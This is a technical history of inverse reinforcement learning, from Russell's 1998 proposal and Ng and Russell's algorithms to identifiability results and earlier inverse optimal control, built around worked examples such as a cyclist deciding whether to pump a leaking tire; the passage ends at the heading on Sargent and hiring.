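# The 1998 proposal to infer reward functions from observed behavior

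## Background: rewards, policies and the paper of 1998

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the task in July 1998 in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. He proposed using the inferred aim to predict the agent, or to build a machine that performs as well, instead of just recording what the agent does in each situation and repeating it.

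The name comes from reversing an older task, reinforcement learning. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *#92*, a podcast interview, the writer Brian Christian explains the two tasks in terms of points. Reinforcement learning starts from a scheme that assigns points and looks for the behavior that collects the most. The inverse task starts from the behavior, which is "presumably" collecting as many points as it can under some scheme, and looks for the scheme. Its results depend heavily on whether that presumption is right.

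Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the modern example of a self-driving car on an entry ramp that has to merge ahead of or behind a car already on the freeway. The car can learn how typical drivers weigh speed against safety from thousands of merges in recordings of real traffic, and then use that knowledge to plan its own merge.

### A cyclist with a leaking tire

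Most work on the task describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The example of a cyclist who commutes on a tire with a slow leak illustrates all five.

Each morning the tire is in one of two states, firm or soft. The cyclist has two possible actions, riding at once or pumping up the tire and arriving late. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, a firm tire that is ridden is still firm the next morning with probability 3/4 and soft with probability 1/4, a soft tire that is ridden stays soft, and a pumped tire is firm the next morning. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action for how good it is for the agent at that moment: 3 for riding on a firm tire, 1 for riding on a soft one, and 0 for pumping. Some authors attach the reward to the state alone.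 The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.8, a reward of 3 is worth 2.4 today if it comes tomorrow and 1.92 if it comes the day after.

A policy specifies the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. "Ride when firm, pump when soft" and "always ride" are both policies. The value of a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward.

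Reward and value can point in different directions. On a soft tire, riding earns 1 and pumping earns 0, so riding has the higher reward. Whether it also has the higher value depends on all the mornings that follow. The mathematician Richard Bellman found the equation that settles such questions in the 1950s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the reward function and P is the transition model. The value of a state, for an agent that acts optimally, is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The expression inside the brackets is called Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

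V appears on both sides of the equation but is still well defined. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that exactly one V satisfies the equation when γ is below 1, and that one can reach it from any starting guess by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. If the cyclist's values start at zero, the first pass gives 3 for a firm tire and 1 for a soft one. Riding looks best on a soft tire at this stage because only today counts. The second pass includes one more morning and gives 5 and 2.4. On a soft tire, pumping is now better than riding, by 2.4 to 1.8. The values settle at 12.5 for firm and 10 for soft. On a soft tire, Q is then 10 for pumping and 9 for riding, so the best policy is to ride when the tire is firm and pump when it is soft.

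With the discount factor γ lowered to 0.3 and everything else unchanged, riding on the soft tire is worth about 1.43 and pumping about 1.20, so once the tire goes soft, the cyclist rides on it every day. Her rewards are the same, but she gives less weight to future ones. An observer who assumed the wrong discount factor might conclude that she likes soft tires.

### Agents that usually choose well

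Bellman's equation gives a single best action in each state, except when actions tie. But Rawat and Rust point out that people in the same recorded situation regularly make different choices, which a model of strictly optimal behavior cannot explain. If the cyclist in the model always pumps a soft tire, the model gives probability zero to her riding without pumping it, so one such morning in the data contradicts the model.

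The usual repair is softmax choice, a model in which better actions are more likely but never certain. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)):

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the better action. At β = 0 the cyclist tosses a coin. At β = 1 the gap between 10 and 9 leads her to pump a soft tire on about 73 percent of mornings, and at β = 5 on more than 99 percent. As β grows further, the model turns back into the strict one. Only differences in Q matter, and β multiplies them, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The parameter therefore means nothing until one has fixed the scale of the rewards. (Rawat and Rust use the letter β for the discount factor and write σ for what is here 1/β.)

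Rawat and Rust find that economists and machine learning researchers interpret the noise differently, so two observers could fit the same formula to the same mornings and disagree about whether the cyclist had reasons for her choices. In the economists' version she makes no mistakes. Each morning every action carries a small private bonus or penalty that she can see and the observer cannot, because it is raining, for example, or she has an early meeting. If these private terms follow the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her deliberate choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. In the machine learning version the agent earns an extra reward for entropy, meaning for keeping its policy unpredictable. Rawat and Rust reasonably doubt that people care about this. Both versions also replace the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed maximum, so their Q values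 differ a little from the cyclist's 10 and 9 and approach them as β grows.

### Where the reward came from

Reinforcement learning means finding a policy with high value when the reward is given or the agent can experience it. The subject was young in the 1990s. Two of its basic methods, temporal difference learning and Q-learning, dated from 1988 and 1989.

Reinforcement learning took the reward as given, as Q-learning shows. The learner keeps a table of estimates of Q(s,a). After each action, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves its old estimate part of the way toward this sum. It needs no transition model, because it observes the next state directly. But it must be given the reward as a number at every step, and it uses whatever number it receives.

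A designer chooses the numerical reward for an artificial agent. This is easy in chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Rawat and Rust contrast this with getting a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious reward formula. Arora and Doshi illustrate the difficulty with a freeway merge. A designer might give +1 to any action that brings the speeds of the two cars closer together near the junction, and −1 to any that drives them apart. A car that learns from this reward will match the speed of traffic, but the reward doesn't encourage it to leave a safe gap to the car in front or the car behind. The designer therefore has to add terms for both gaps and adjust their weights by trial and error.

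Few people in AI were worrying about this, partly because few were using the framework. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that after its appearance in the late 1980s reinforcement learning "was not widely known or taught", and that most AI researchers had never heard of a Markov decision process. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, which came out in late 1994, was partly an attempt to connect AI with fields where such ideas were known, including operations research and economics. *Defining Intelligence* also gives the definition of intelligence he had been working with, which is the ability to choose actions that are likely to achieve one's objectives. Both this definition and reinforcement learning took the objectives as settled, while the 1998 proposal addressed the case in which they are not.

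### Three pages at a theory conference

Russell's paper appeared on July 24, 1998, on pages 101 to 103 of the proceedings of COLT '98, the eleventh Conference on Computational Learning Theory. COLT is a meeting for people who prove theorems about what can be learned from data and how much data it takes. The paper's title identifies it as an extended abstract, a format with room to pose a problem but very little room to solve it.

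Those three pages also dealt with learning agents for uncertain environments, the subject named in the title. Russell had covered that subject a year earlier in *Uncertain Learning Agents*, a one-paragraph abstract for an invited talk. He argued that AI had only recently begun to take seriously the problem of partial observability, in which an agent sees only part of its environment. He thought partial observability was perhaps the main reason an intelligent agent needs memory and internal representations. The cyclist above could always tell a firm tire from a soft one, but if the leak were too slow to feel, she would have to remember when she last pumped the tire and estimate its state from that.

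The 1997 abstract describes work on methods for learning models of such environments, for using the models to keep track of events, and for reinforcement learning with behavior described at several levels of detail. It treats reinforcement learning as a tool for building an agent and does not suggest studying an existing agent by inferring its rewards from its behavior. A one-paragraph abstract is weak evidence of what Russell was thinking in 1997, but in print, at least, he seems to have added the inverse problem in 1998 to a research program already under way.

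The purpose of the addition is clearer. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell alluded to a possible use in building computational models of human and animal behavior, which are hard to specify by hand. This differs from designing a robot to scramble an egg, because an animal has no designer who could supply the reward function. To describe an animal's behavior as reinforcement learning, someone has to find out what the reward is.

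Methods followed two years later, when Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) defined the problem as "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" and gave three algorithms for it. Ng and Russell named two uses for inverse reinforcement learning, finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing, which continues the theme of the 1998 paper, and apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill from an expert.

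Later writers do not always distinguish the 1998 paper from the 2000 paper. Rawat and Rust say that Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Arora and Doshi credit Russell's 1998 paper with introducing it, and also with the claim that a reward function carries over to new circumstances better than a policy does. The best-known wording of that claim, in which the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" description of a task, comes from the 2000 paper.

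### Two stories about walking

There are two published accounts of how Russell came to the idea. Both are about walking, and both appeared more than twenty years later.

One account comes from Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Russell was struck in the 1990s by how alike people walk, across cultures and across time. Imitation did not seem to be the whole explanation, since people who simply copied the walkers around them would be expected to develop local styles of walking, much like local accents. Perhaps people everywhere were arriving at the same solution to the same physical problem, and the common gait was the best one by some measure. Russell suspected that the gait was optimal but did not know what it was optimal for. It is easy to follow how this reasoning led to that question, though the step from uniformity to optimality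 is open to doubt, since an inherited pattern of movement would also look the same everywhere.

The other account, in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, is about a cricket. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, Russell watches a cricket walk over various kinds of terrain and wants to understand and reproduce its gait. To do so, he first has to determine the cricket's reward function, the feedback from which the animal learns that it is walking properly. The summary then describes a procedure that starts from prior guesses about the reward and adjusts them until they predict the behavior. That part is better read as an explanation of the technique than as a memory of 1998, because researchers did not publish Bayesian methods of this kind until the following decade.

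The stories are compatible, since a person can wonder about pedestrians and crickets in the same year, and both raise the same kind of puzzle. The published record supports them only in a general way, in that Arora and Doshi find an interest in human and animal behavior in the 1998 text. Neither story rests on anything written down at the time, so both are best treated as recollections, which tend to become tidier over time.

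Researchers have since done something close to the insect version in the laboratory. An August 2026 press release, AlphaGalileo's *Six-Legged Robot Learns to Walk from a Stick Insect*, describes how Yuchen Wang, Dai Owaki and three colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goal of walking from only a few recorded steps of a stick insect. They then transferred that goal to a six-legged robot with a different body, and the robot walked.

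## The problem Russell posed and what an observer can deduce

In the problem posed by Russell's 1998 paper, an observer has to determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing. The observer has measurements of the agent's behavior over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. This formulation assumes that the agent is optimizing something, as do most of the early results.

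### What each input contributes

The observer's evidence is the agent's behavior, which has to extend over time because an act may serve a later purpose. An observer who saw the cyclist only on one morning, pumping up a soft tire, could easily conclude that she enjoys pumping. The behavior also has to come from different circumstances, because an agent that always faces the same choice keeps making the same decision.

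The observations may also be noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) describes an intruder who must learn a guard's hallway patrol to slip past unseen. Earlier work had assumed that the learner's observations were noise-free. The paper drops that assumption, and its method outperformed the comparison method as the noise increased.

The sensory inputs show what information the agent had. Suppose a train passenger stands a few steps from an empty seat. If she could see the seat, she presumably prefers to stand, but if a suitcase hid it, an observer can't infer her preference from her standing. Without a record of what she saw, the observer could mistake her not knowing about the seat for a preference for standing. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) addresses this problem by inferring the agent's beliefs together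 with its preferences. The method assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of its task but not the exact parameters. The paper tests it on a simulated version of a neuroscience task in which the subject catches fireflies in virtual reality.

A choice is evidence of a preference only if the observer knows what the other choices would have led to, so the observer's model of the environment must include the agent's body. Someone who did not know that penguins cannot fly might infer that they dislike flying. The agent can also be wrong about its own situation, like a driver who expects a rental car to brake harder than it does. To account for such errors, Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), inferred what people believe about the dynamics of a system. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this allowed them to infer people's intentions more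 accurately.

Russell's list does not include the discount factor, though the observer needs that too, as the cyclist's case showed.

### The condition on the reward

Ng and Russell solved an easier version of the problem in 2000. Their observer knows the transition model, the discount factor and the agent's entire policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. The agent always knows which state it is in, so the observer needs no separate record of the agent's sensory inputs. The reward depends only on the state. The observer must then find which reward functions make the observed policy optimal.

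With N states, the reward function R is a column of N numbers. Each action a has an N-by-N table P_a, whose row s lists the probability of each next state if the agent takes action a in state s. Row s of P*, the table for the observed policy, is row s of the table for the action the agent chooses in state s. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged when multiplied by it.

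The derivation starts with the value of following the observed policy. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V = R + γP*V

Moving the V terms to one side gives (I − γP*)V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP*)^(-1) R

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP* + γ²(P*)² + …, and its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, with later visits discounted. The formula for V therefore adds up the rewards of all the states, each weighted by how often and how soon the agent reaches that state.

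The next step compares actions. Suppose the agent takes action a once and then goes back to its usual policy. From state s, this is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry for s in P_aV. Doing the usual thing is worth R(s) plus γ times the entry for s in P*V. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of robotics lecture slides, shows line by line, R(s) appears on both sides and drops out. So does γ. The usual action is at least as good as a in every state exactly when P*V ≥ P_aV, entry by entry. Substituting the formula for V gives the condition, which has to hold for every other action a:

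(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)^(-1) R ≥ 0

A reward function can explain the policy if and only if it meets the condition. If it doesn't, the agent could do better by changing its action in some state. If it does, no single change of action helps, so V satisfies Bellman's equation, and because that equation has only one solution, the policy already earns the highest possible value.

The observer knows everything to the left of R, so the condition is a list of linear inequalities, one for each state and alternative action, in N unknowns. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the solutions geometrically. If the observer limits the size of the rewards, the candidate reward functions fill a region with flat sides, because each inequality rules out everything on one side of a plane. Inverse reinforcement learning in this setting means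 finding that region and then deciding how to handle the many candidates in it.

### From A to B

A two-state example shows how large the region can be. An agent can be at A or B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent moves from A to B and stays there.

Under this policy the next state is always B, so both rows of P* are (0, 1). The rows of (I − γP*)^(-1) are then (1, 9) and (0, 10), which gives

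V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B)

V(B) = 10R(B)

At A the agent could instead stay, and at B it could instead go back to A. In both cases the condition requires V(B) ≥ V(A), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The observer can deduce nothing else. B may be far better than A or barely better, or the agent may be indifferent and have ended up at B by chance. Watching it stay at B for longer would not show which of these is true.

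If the path from A to B passes through other cells, we can set R(A) to 0 and the reward of each intermediate cell to −1. The agent can always stay at A, which is worth 0.

With one cell in between, the journey is worth 0 at A, then −1 discounted once, then R(B) forever, discounted twice:

−0.9 + 0.81 × 10R(B)

If the agent sets out, this total must be at least 0, so R(B) is at least 0.9/8.1, or 0.111. With two cells in between, the total is

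−0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10R(B)

If the agent stays at A this time, the total is at most 0, so R(B) is at most 1.71/7.29, or 0.235. Russell's phrase about a variety of circumstances matters in practice because two decisions in two new layouts have confined R(B) to a narrow interval, while any amount of watching in the original layout would have shown only which of the two places was at least as good.

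The interval depends on conventions for the scale and zero point of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 100 or adding 7 to every state's reward would not change the agent's behavior. The observer has learned only that B's advantage over A is between 11 and 23 percent of A's advantage over an intermediate cell. The interval also depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.5, the same two decisions would put R(B) between 1 and 3. An observer who assumed the wrong γ would get a precise but wrong answer and couldn't detect the error from the data.

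Amin and Singh give a similar example in a maze, where an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like a square y, though less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same moves in this maze, but an observer can distinguish them by rearranging the walls. In one new maze, the agent's behavior shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so the observer can estimate how the two rewards compare.

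### Rewards that fit any behavior

If every reward is zero, the left side of the condition is zero, so the condition holds for every policy in every environment. The agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does is optimal. The same is true if every state has the same reward.

Russell seems to have known from the start that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that even perfect information about optimal behavior does not single out one answer. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit the 1998 paper with this observation. They add that if the reward may depend on the action as well as the state, one can explain any policy by giving the action the agent takes any positive reward and every other action 0, which only restates the policy.

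Non-uniqueness is less of a problem than these cases suggest, because the term covers several different things, which Amin and Singh distinguish. One is the choice of units. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behavior in every possible environment as the rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it makes no sense to ask which set is the true one. Another is the all-zero reward, which no experiment can rule out, but an observer who believes that the agent wants something can safely ignore it. The ambiguity between x alone and x with y is more serious because the two lead to different behavior in other environments, but more experiments can remove it.

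An agent that follows softmax choice gives away more, since the frequency of each action reveals how far apart the Q values are. Even so, it does not give away everything. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy of this kind one can pick a value v(s) for each state completely at random, and there will be exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed policy:

R(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

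Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The cyclist has two states and two actions, so there are four rewards to find. Her behavior gives only two independent numbers, the probability that she pumps a firm tire and the probability that she pumps a soft one. This leaves two numbers free, one for each state, which is why so many different rewards fit her behavior.

Suppose she pumps a soft tire on 73 percent of mornings and β is 1. An observer who sets v to zero everywhere infers a reward of −0.31 for pumping a soft tire and −1.31 for riding on it. These rewards describe a woman who prefers pumping to riding by 1 point and does not care about the state of the tire tomorrow. In fact, riding on a soft tire earns her 1 point more than pumping, and she pumps for the benefit of future mornings. Both descriptions fit her behavior perfectly. Cao and colleagues consider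 separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the subject, and note that many later methods tacitly assume a shortsighted agent.

Their paper also contains a remedy. If the observer sees the policies that the same reward produces under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the observer can determine the reward up to an added constant. Using two environments is much more practical, since it is hard to see how one would give a person two discount factors.

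How closely the inferred reward must match the true one depends on what the observer wants it for. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. A wrong reward can therefore be good enough for copying a skill in the same setting, but explaining why the expert acts that way, or predicting what the expert will do elsewhere, requires more.

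### How Ng and Russell chose among the candidates

Ng and Russell had a single environment, so they needed a rule for picking one reward function out of the region. They preferred rewards that make the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. They measured this by adding up, over all states, the gap in value between the observed action and the next best one. The all-zero reward scores zero because it makes all actions equally good.

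The rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise one could widen every gap just by multiplying R by a thousand. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty for large rewards. In Amin and Singh's notation, slightly simplified, the chosen R is the one that maximizes

Σₛ minₐ [ (P*(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP*)^(-1) R ] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|

among the reward functions that satisfy the condition and stay within the limit. P*(s) and P_a(s) are the rows for state s, the minimum runs over the actions that the agent did not take, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that this form of penalty favors reward functions that are zero in all but a few states. One can rewrite the minimum and the absolute values as further linear inequalities, so the whole task becomes a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves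 efficiently.

Applying the rule to A and B exposes its weakness. Both gaps equal R(B) − R(A). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the program returns 1 for B and −1 for A when λ is below 2, and 0 for both when λ is above 2. The behavior shows only that B is at least as good as A, and the rest of the answer comes from the limit and the penalty. When λ is below 2, the rewards are as extreme as the limit allows, though nothing in the data suggests that the agent finds A unpleasant.

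Ng and Russell tried the method on a five-by-five grid. Only the cell in the upper right corner carried a reward, and the agent sometimes moved in a random direction instead of the one it chose. From the optimal policy for this grid, the program recovered a reward that became simpler as they raised the penalty weight λ, and with a suitable λ it came close to the true one. The test was easy for the method because the penalty favors rewards confined to a single cell.

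Amin and Singh later tested the rule on a harder task. They generated 100 random layouts of a ten-by-ten grid with walls, in which one cell was worth 10 points, five cells were worth 1 point each, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried several values of λ on each layout. Even the best combination of layout and λ left an error of more than 5 points, over half the largest reward. Given only one environment, the rule could not reliably distinguish the 10-point cell from the 1-point cells. Its output is therefore only one possible explanation of the behavior, chosen for neatness.

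A table of states is no use when the state is a continuous quantity. For this case the 2000 paper writes the reward as a weighted sum of features and looks for the weights:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ is a feature, such as a car's speed, and each α is its weight. There are now infinitely many inequalities, one or more for every state, so the program checks only a sample of them. If no choice of weights makes the observed policy exactly optimal, the program allows some violations of the inequalities but penalizes them.

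The test problem was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The true reward was −1 for every step before the car reached the top. Ng and Russell used features that depended only on the car's position, and the reward they recovered matched the true one closely. They then moved the reward to a stretch around the valley floor, so that the best policy was to park there. The method again recovered the main shape of the reward, with some distortion toward one end of the track.

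A third algorithm works from recorded trajectories, so the observer doesn't need to know the whole policy. It starts with one random policy for comparison. In each round, it estimates the value of the observed behavior and of every comparison policy by averaging over many trials, then looks for feature weights that maximize the estimated advantage of the observed behavior. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to the comparison set, and repeats. After about 15 rounds in a continuous version of the grid problem, the policy that was optimal for the estimated reward did as well as the truly optimal policy, to within the accuracy of the measurement. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, lecture slides from Brown University, calls this algorithm "not very practical/efficient but still important first step".

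Researchers have since proposed other rules for choosing among the candidate rewards, but these rules don't supply the missing evidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed. It lists maximum-margin methods, which descend from the idea of the widest gap, and maximum-entropy methods, which select the reward that commits the observer to the least beyond what the demonstrations support.

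### Watching one person through many tasks

The missing evidence has to come from new circumstances. Amin and Singh first worked out how many an experimenter with unlimited power over the environment would need. The experimenter starts by pairing off the states and giving the agent choices like the one between A and B to see which of each pair it prefers. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which shows where the state falls between the best and the worst. Because the experimenter can test many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh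 concede that nobody has this much control over an agent's surroundings.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a more everyday setting. A machine performs a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own reward, which the machine is given, such as a reward for completing a parallel parking maneuver. The person also has a private reward that stays the same in every task and covers concerns such as courtesy to other drivers. A car given only the task reward might complete the maneuver but block in the cars next to it. The person wants the machine to maximize the sum of the two rewards, but can't write the private one down.

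If the machine can choose the tasks, it can learn the private reward to within an error ε from a number of demonstrations that grows only with log(1/ε). The proof uses an environment in which every state offers a choice between staying put and leaving for a reference state whose reward is 0. The machine adds a known task reward to each state and watches whether the person stays or leaves. The choice shows whether the private reward is above or below a threshold, and the next task halves the remaining interval. If the private rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations bring the error below 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration tests all of them together. The task reward also gives the machine a fixed unit of measurement, as the penalty of 1 per cell did on the way to B, so only an added constant remains undetermined.

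More often the machine does not choose its tasks, and Amin and colleagues allow for the worst possible sequence of them. The machine proposes a policy for each task. A policy that falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates the right behavior. The machine maintains an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere with one dimension for each unknown number) that contains every private reward still possible, and it acts as if the center were the true reward. Each mistake shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the center. The machine discards the other half and draws a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left.

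The volume shrinks by a guaranteed factor each time, so the total number of mistakes is at most a constant times d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknowns. This limit holds however long the sequence of tasks is, but it is not small. The explicit formula in the proof gives a limit of about 1,065 mistakes for ten unknowns and an ε of 0.1. Amin and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every method makes at least a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε).

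The bound limits the machine's mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it ever discovers the private reward. If the same task comes up every day, the machine needs only one demonstration, which it can copy from then on. It doesn't learn what the person would want in another situation, and doesn't need to until one arises. Varied tasks lead to mistakes at first, but they also let the machine learn about the person. If every action in an environment has the same effect, all actions are equally good, and the machine can't infer a preference however long it watches.

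The guarantees require a person who knows the optimal behavior, demonstrates it without error and notices every significant shortfall. Amin and colleagues defend the last requirement on the grounds that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This seems fair for parking but less so for harms that take years to appear. In a further result, the person doesn't have to provide a complete policy and only shows what to do from the point where the machine went wrong. The limit on mistakes then grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², because single demonstrations are partly random. People who make mistakes themselves need a different analysis.

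### The questions of 1998 today

Later authors report three research questions in the 1998 paper: how to determine the reward an agent is optimizing, whether behavior determines that reward at all, and whether the approach can produce computational models of human and animal behavior.

The question of whether behavior determines the reward has the clearest answer. An observer who sees the agent in only one environment cannot identify the reward, even with perfect knowledge of the policy. If the environments or tasks vary enough, the observer can identify it up to a constant and, in some settings, a choice of units, provided that the agent behaves as the model assumes.

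Ng and Russell showed how to find a reward for problems small enough to write out as tables. The tables grow quickly. A robot arm whose position is described by six numbers, each measured on a coarse scale of ten steps, has a million states, and P_a then has a trillion entries. Most later methods also have to solve a full decision problem each time they revise the reward. Approximation has nevertheless allowed the idea to be applied to much larger problems. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent, and they know of no larger published application.

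The other two inputs on Russell's list have become research topics of their own. Arora and Doshi review methods for observers with inaccurate or incomplete perception and for observers with an incomplete model of the environment. Whether the inferred rewards are a good account of what motivates people and animals remains an open empirical question.

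## Earlier inference of aims from choices in control theory and economics

Control engineers had studied a version of Russell's problem, how to infer an aim from behavior, since 1964, and economists had been estimating the goals of firms and managers since the 1970s. Russell knew some of this work. His 1998 paper cites a book on decisions with several objectives, a study of how firms hire, and a manuscript on whether people obey Bellman's principle. It does not cite the 1964 paper in which the control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed almost the same question that Ng and Russell answered for Markov decision processes in 2000.

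### Kalman's inverse problem

Control theory designs rules that keep a system, such as an aircraft or a furnace, close to a desired condition. An engineer usually chooses a cost and then computes the controller that minimizes it. Kalman started from the controller and asked which costs it minimizes. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) called Kalman's work the first published study of this inverse problem, and *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) credits him with inventing the field.

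Kalman's observer knows the system's equations and the complete control law. Both are linear, there is one control variable, and the controller can measure the whole state. The cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, is quadratic, meaning it adds up squared deviations and squared control effort over time.

In the simplest case the state is a single number x, such as the difference between a room's temperature and its target. Left alone, the difference dies away at rate a. The controller applies u = −Kx, so K measures how hard it pushes back:

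dx/dt = −ax + u

cost = ∫ (Qx² + u²) dt

The unknown is Q, the weight the controller gives to deviations compared with effort. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, worked it out:

Q = K(K + 2a)

With a = 1 and K = 2, Q is 8. A controller that pushes back harder must care more about deviations.

The formula can also give a negative weight. Suppose the deviation grows on its own, like the tilt of a broom balanced on a palm, so that a = −1. Any K above 1 brings the tilt back to zero, but K = 1.5 gives Q = −0.75, which would reward tilt. K = 2 removes the tilt faster and also uses less effort in total, 2 units instead of 2.25 from a starting tilt of 1, because the tilt has less time to grow. So a controller can bring the deviation back to zero and still not be optimal for any sensible cost of this form.

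As Obermayer and Muckler put it, Kalman's general answer is that an optimal control law must be stable, and that a law is optimal if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. The broom controller with K = 1.5 fails this test because its feedback doubles the effect of slow variations.

Whether a controller is optimal for some cost depends on which costs the observer allows. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that if the cost may include a product of state and control, every linear system with ordinary feedback is optimal for some quadratic cost. With one variable, (u + Kx)² is such a cost, because it is zero exactly when the controller follows its existing rule, u = −Kx. Like a reward for whatever action an agent takes, this cost explains little about the behavior.

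Control theorists also found that many costs can fit one controller. Yokoyama reviews an example by Suga in which a controller pushes a cart with force u = −(y + √3v), where y is the cart's position and v its speed. This minimizes the total of y² + v² + u². It also minimizes the total of y² + cyv + v² + u² for any number c, because the product yv always adds up to minus half the squared starting position by the time the cart comes to rest at the target. The extra term appears to reward or penalize moving toward the target, but the controller can't affect its total. The freedom to choose state values in Cao and colleagues' softmax case is of the same kind. Casti's *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory* (1980) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for two costs to produce the same control law.

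Obermayer and Muckler had already tried the method on people. In a report for NASA, they took published equations for how human operators track a moving signal and calculated what each operator would have to be minimizing. One of their motives was that engineers were choosing what a controller should minimize by trial and error, until the resulting controller looked good. They called this choice "arbitrary and subjective".

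The results were poor. In the simplest task, the weight on error ranged from under 7 to over 500, depending on the signal the operator was following. In harder tasks some weights were negative, which would mean that the operator preferred error. There was little data, generally from one person per condition, and the calculation ignored reaction time. Obermayer and Muckler suspected that the operators were also responding to quantities missing from the fitted equations. In one case, adding such a quantity removed the negative weight. The researchers could not tell whether the people were failing to optimize or the model was a poor description of them, a difficulty that persists in the field.

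### Weights from questions

The book on Russell's list, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), explains how an analyst can learn a person's preferences by asking about them. It covers choices in which several attributes matter and shows how to find the weight the person gives to each.

An analyst can measure how much someone choosing an apartment cares about rent and commute. The analyst offers a choice between a certain outcome, with the best commute and the worst rent, and a gamble that gives the best of both with probability p and the worst of both otherwise. The analyst varies p until the person has no preference between the two. If that happens at p = 0.6, and the two attributes contribute separately to the total, the commute has a weight of 0.6 and the rent a weight of 0.4. A multiattribute reward has the same structure, with features in place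 of attributes.

The method requires someone who can answer hypothetical questions and whose answers match what they would do. It also treats the decision as a single choice among finished outcomes. The cyclist's decision to pump does not fit, because its benefit depends on what she does on later mornings. An analyst could ask her to compare whole histories instead, but with two states and two actions there are about 10¹⁸ possible thirty-day histories. Assuming that value is a discounted sum of rewards reduces the unknowns to four, but the observer must then work out how each choice affects all the later ones.

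### Sargent on hiring

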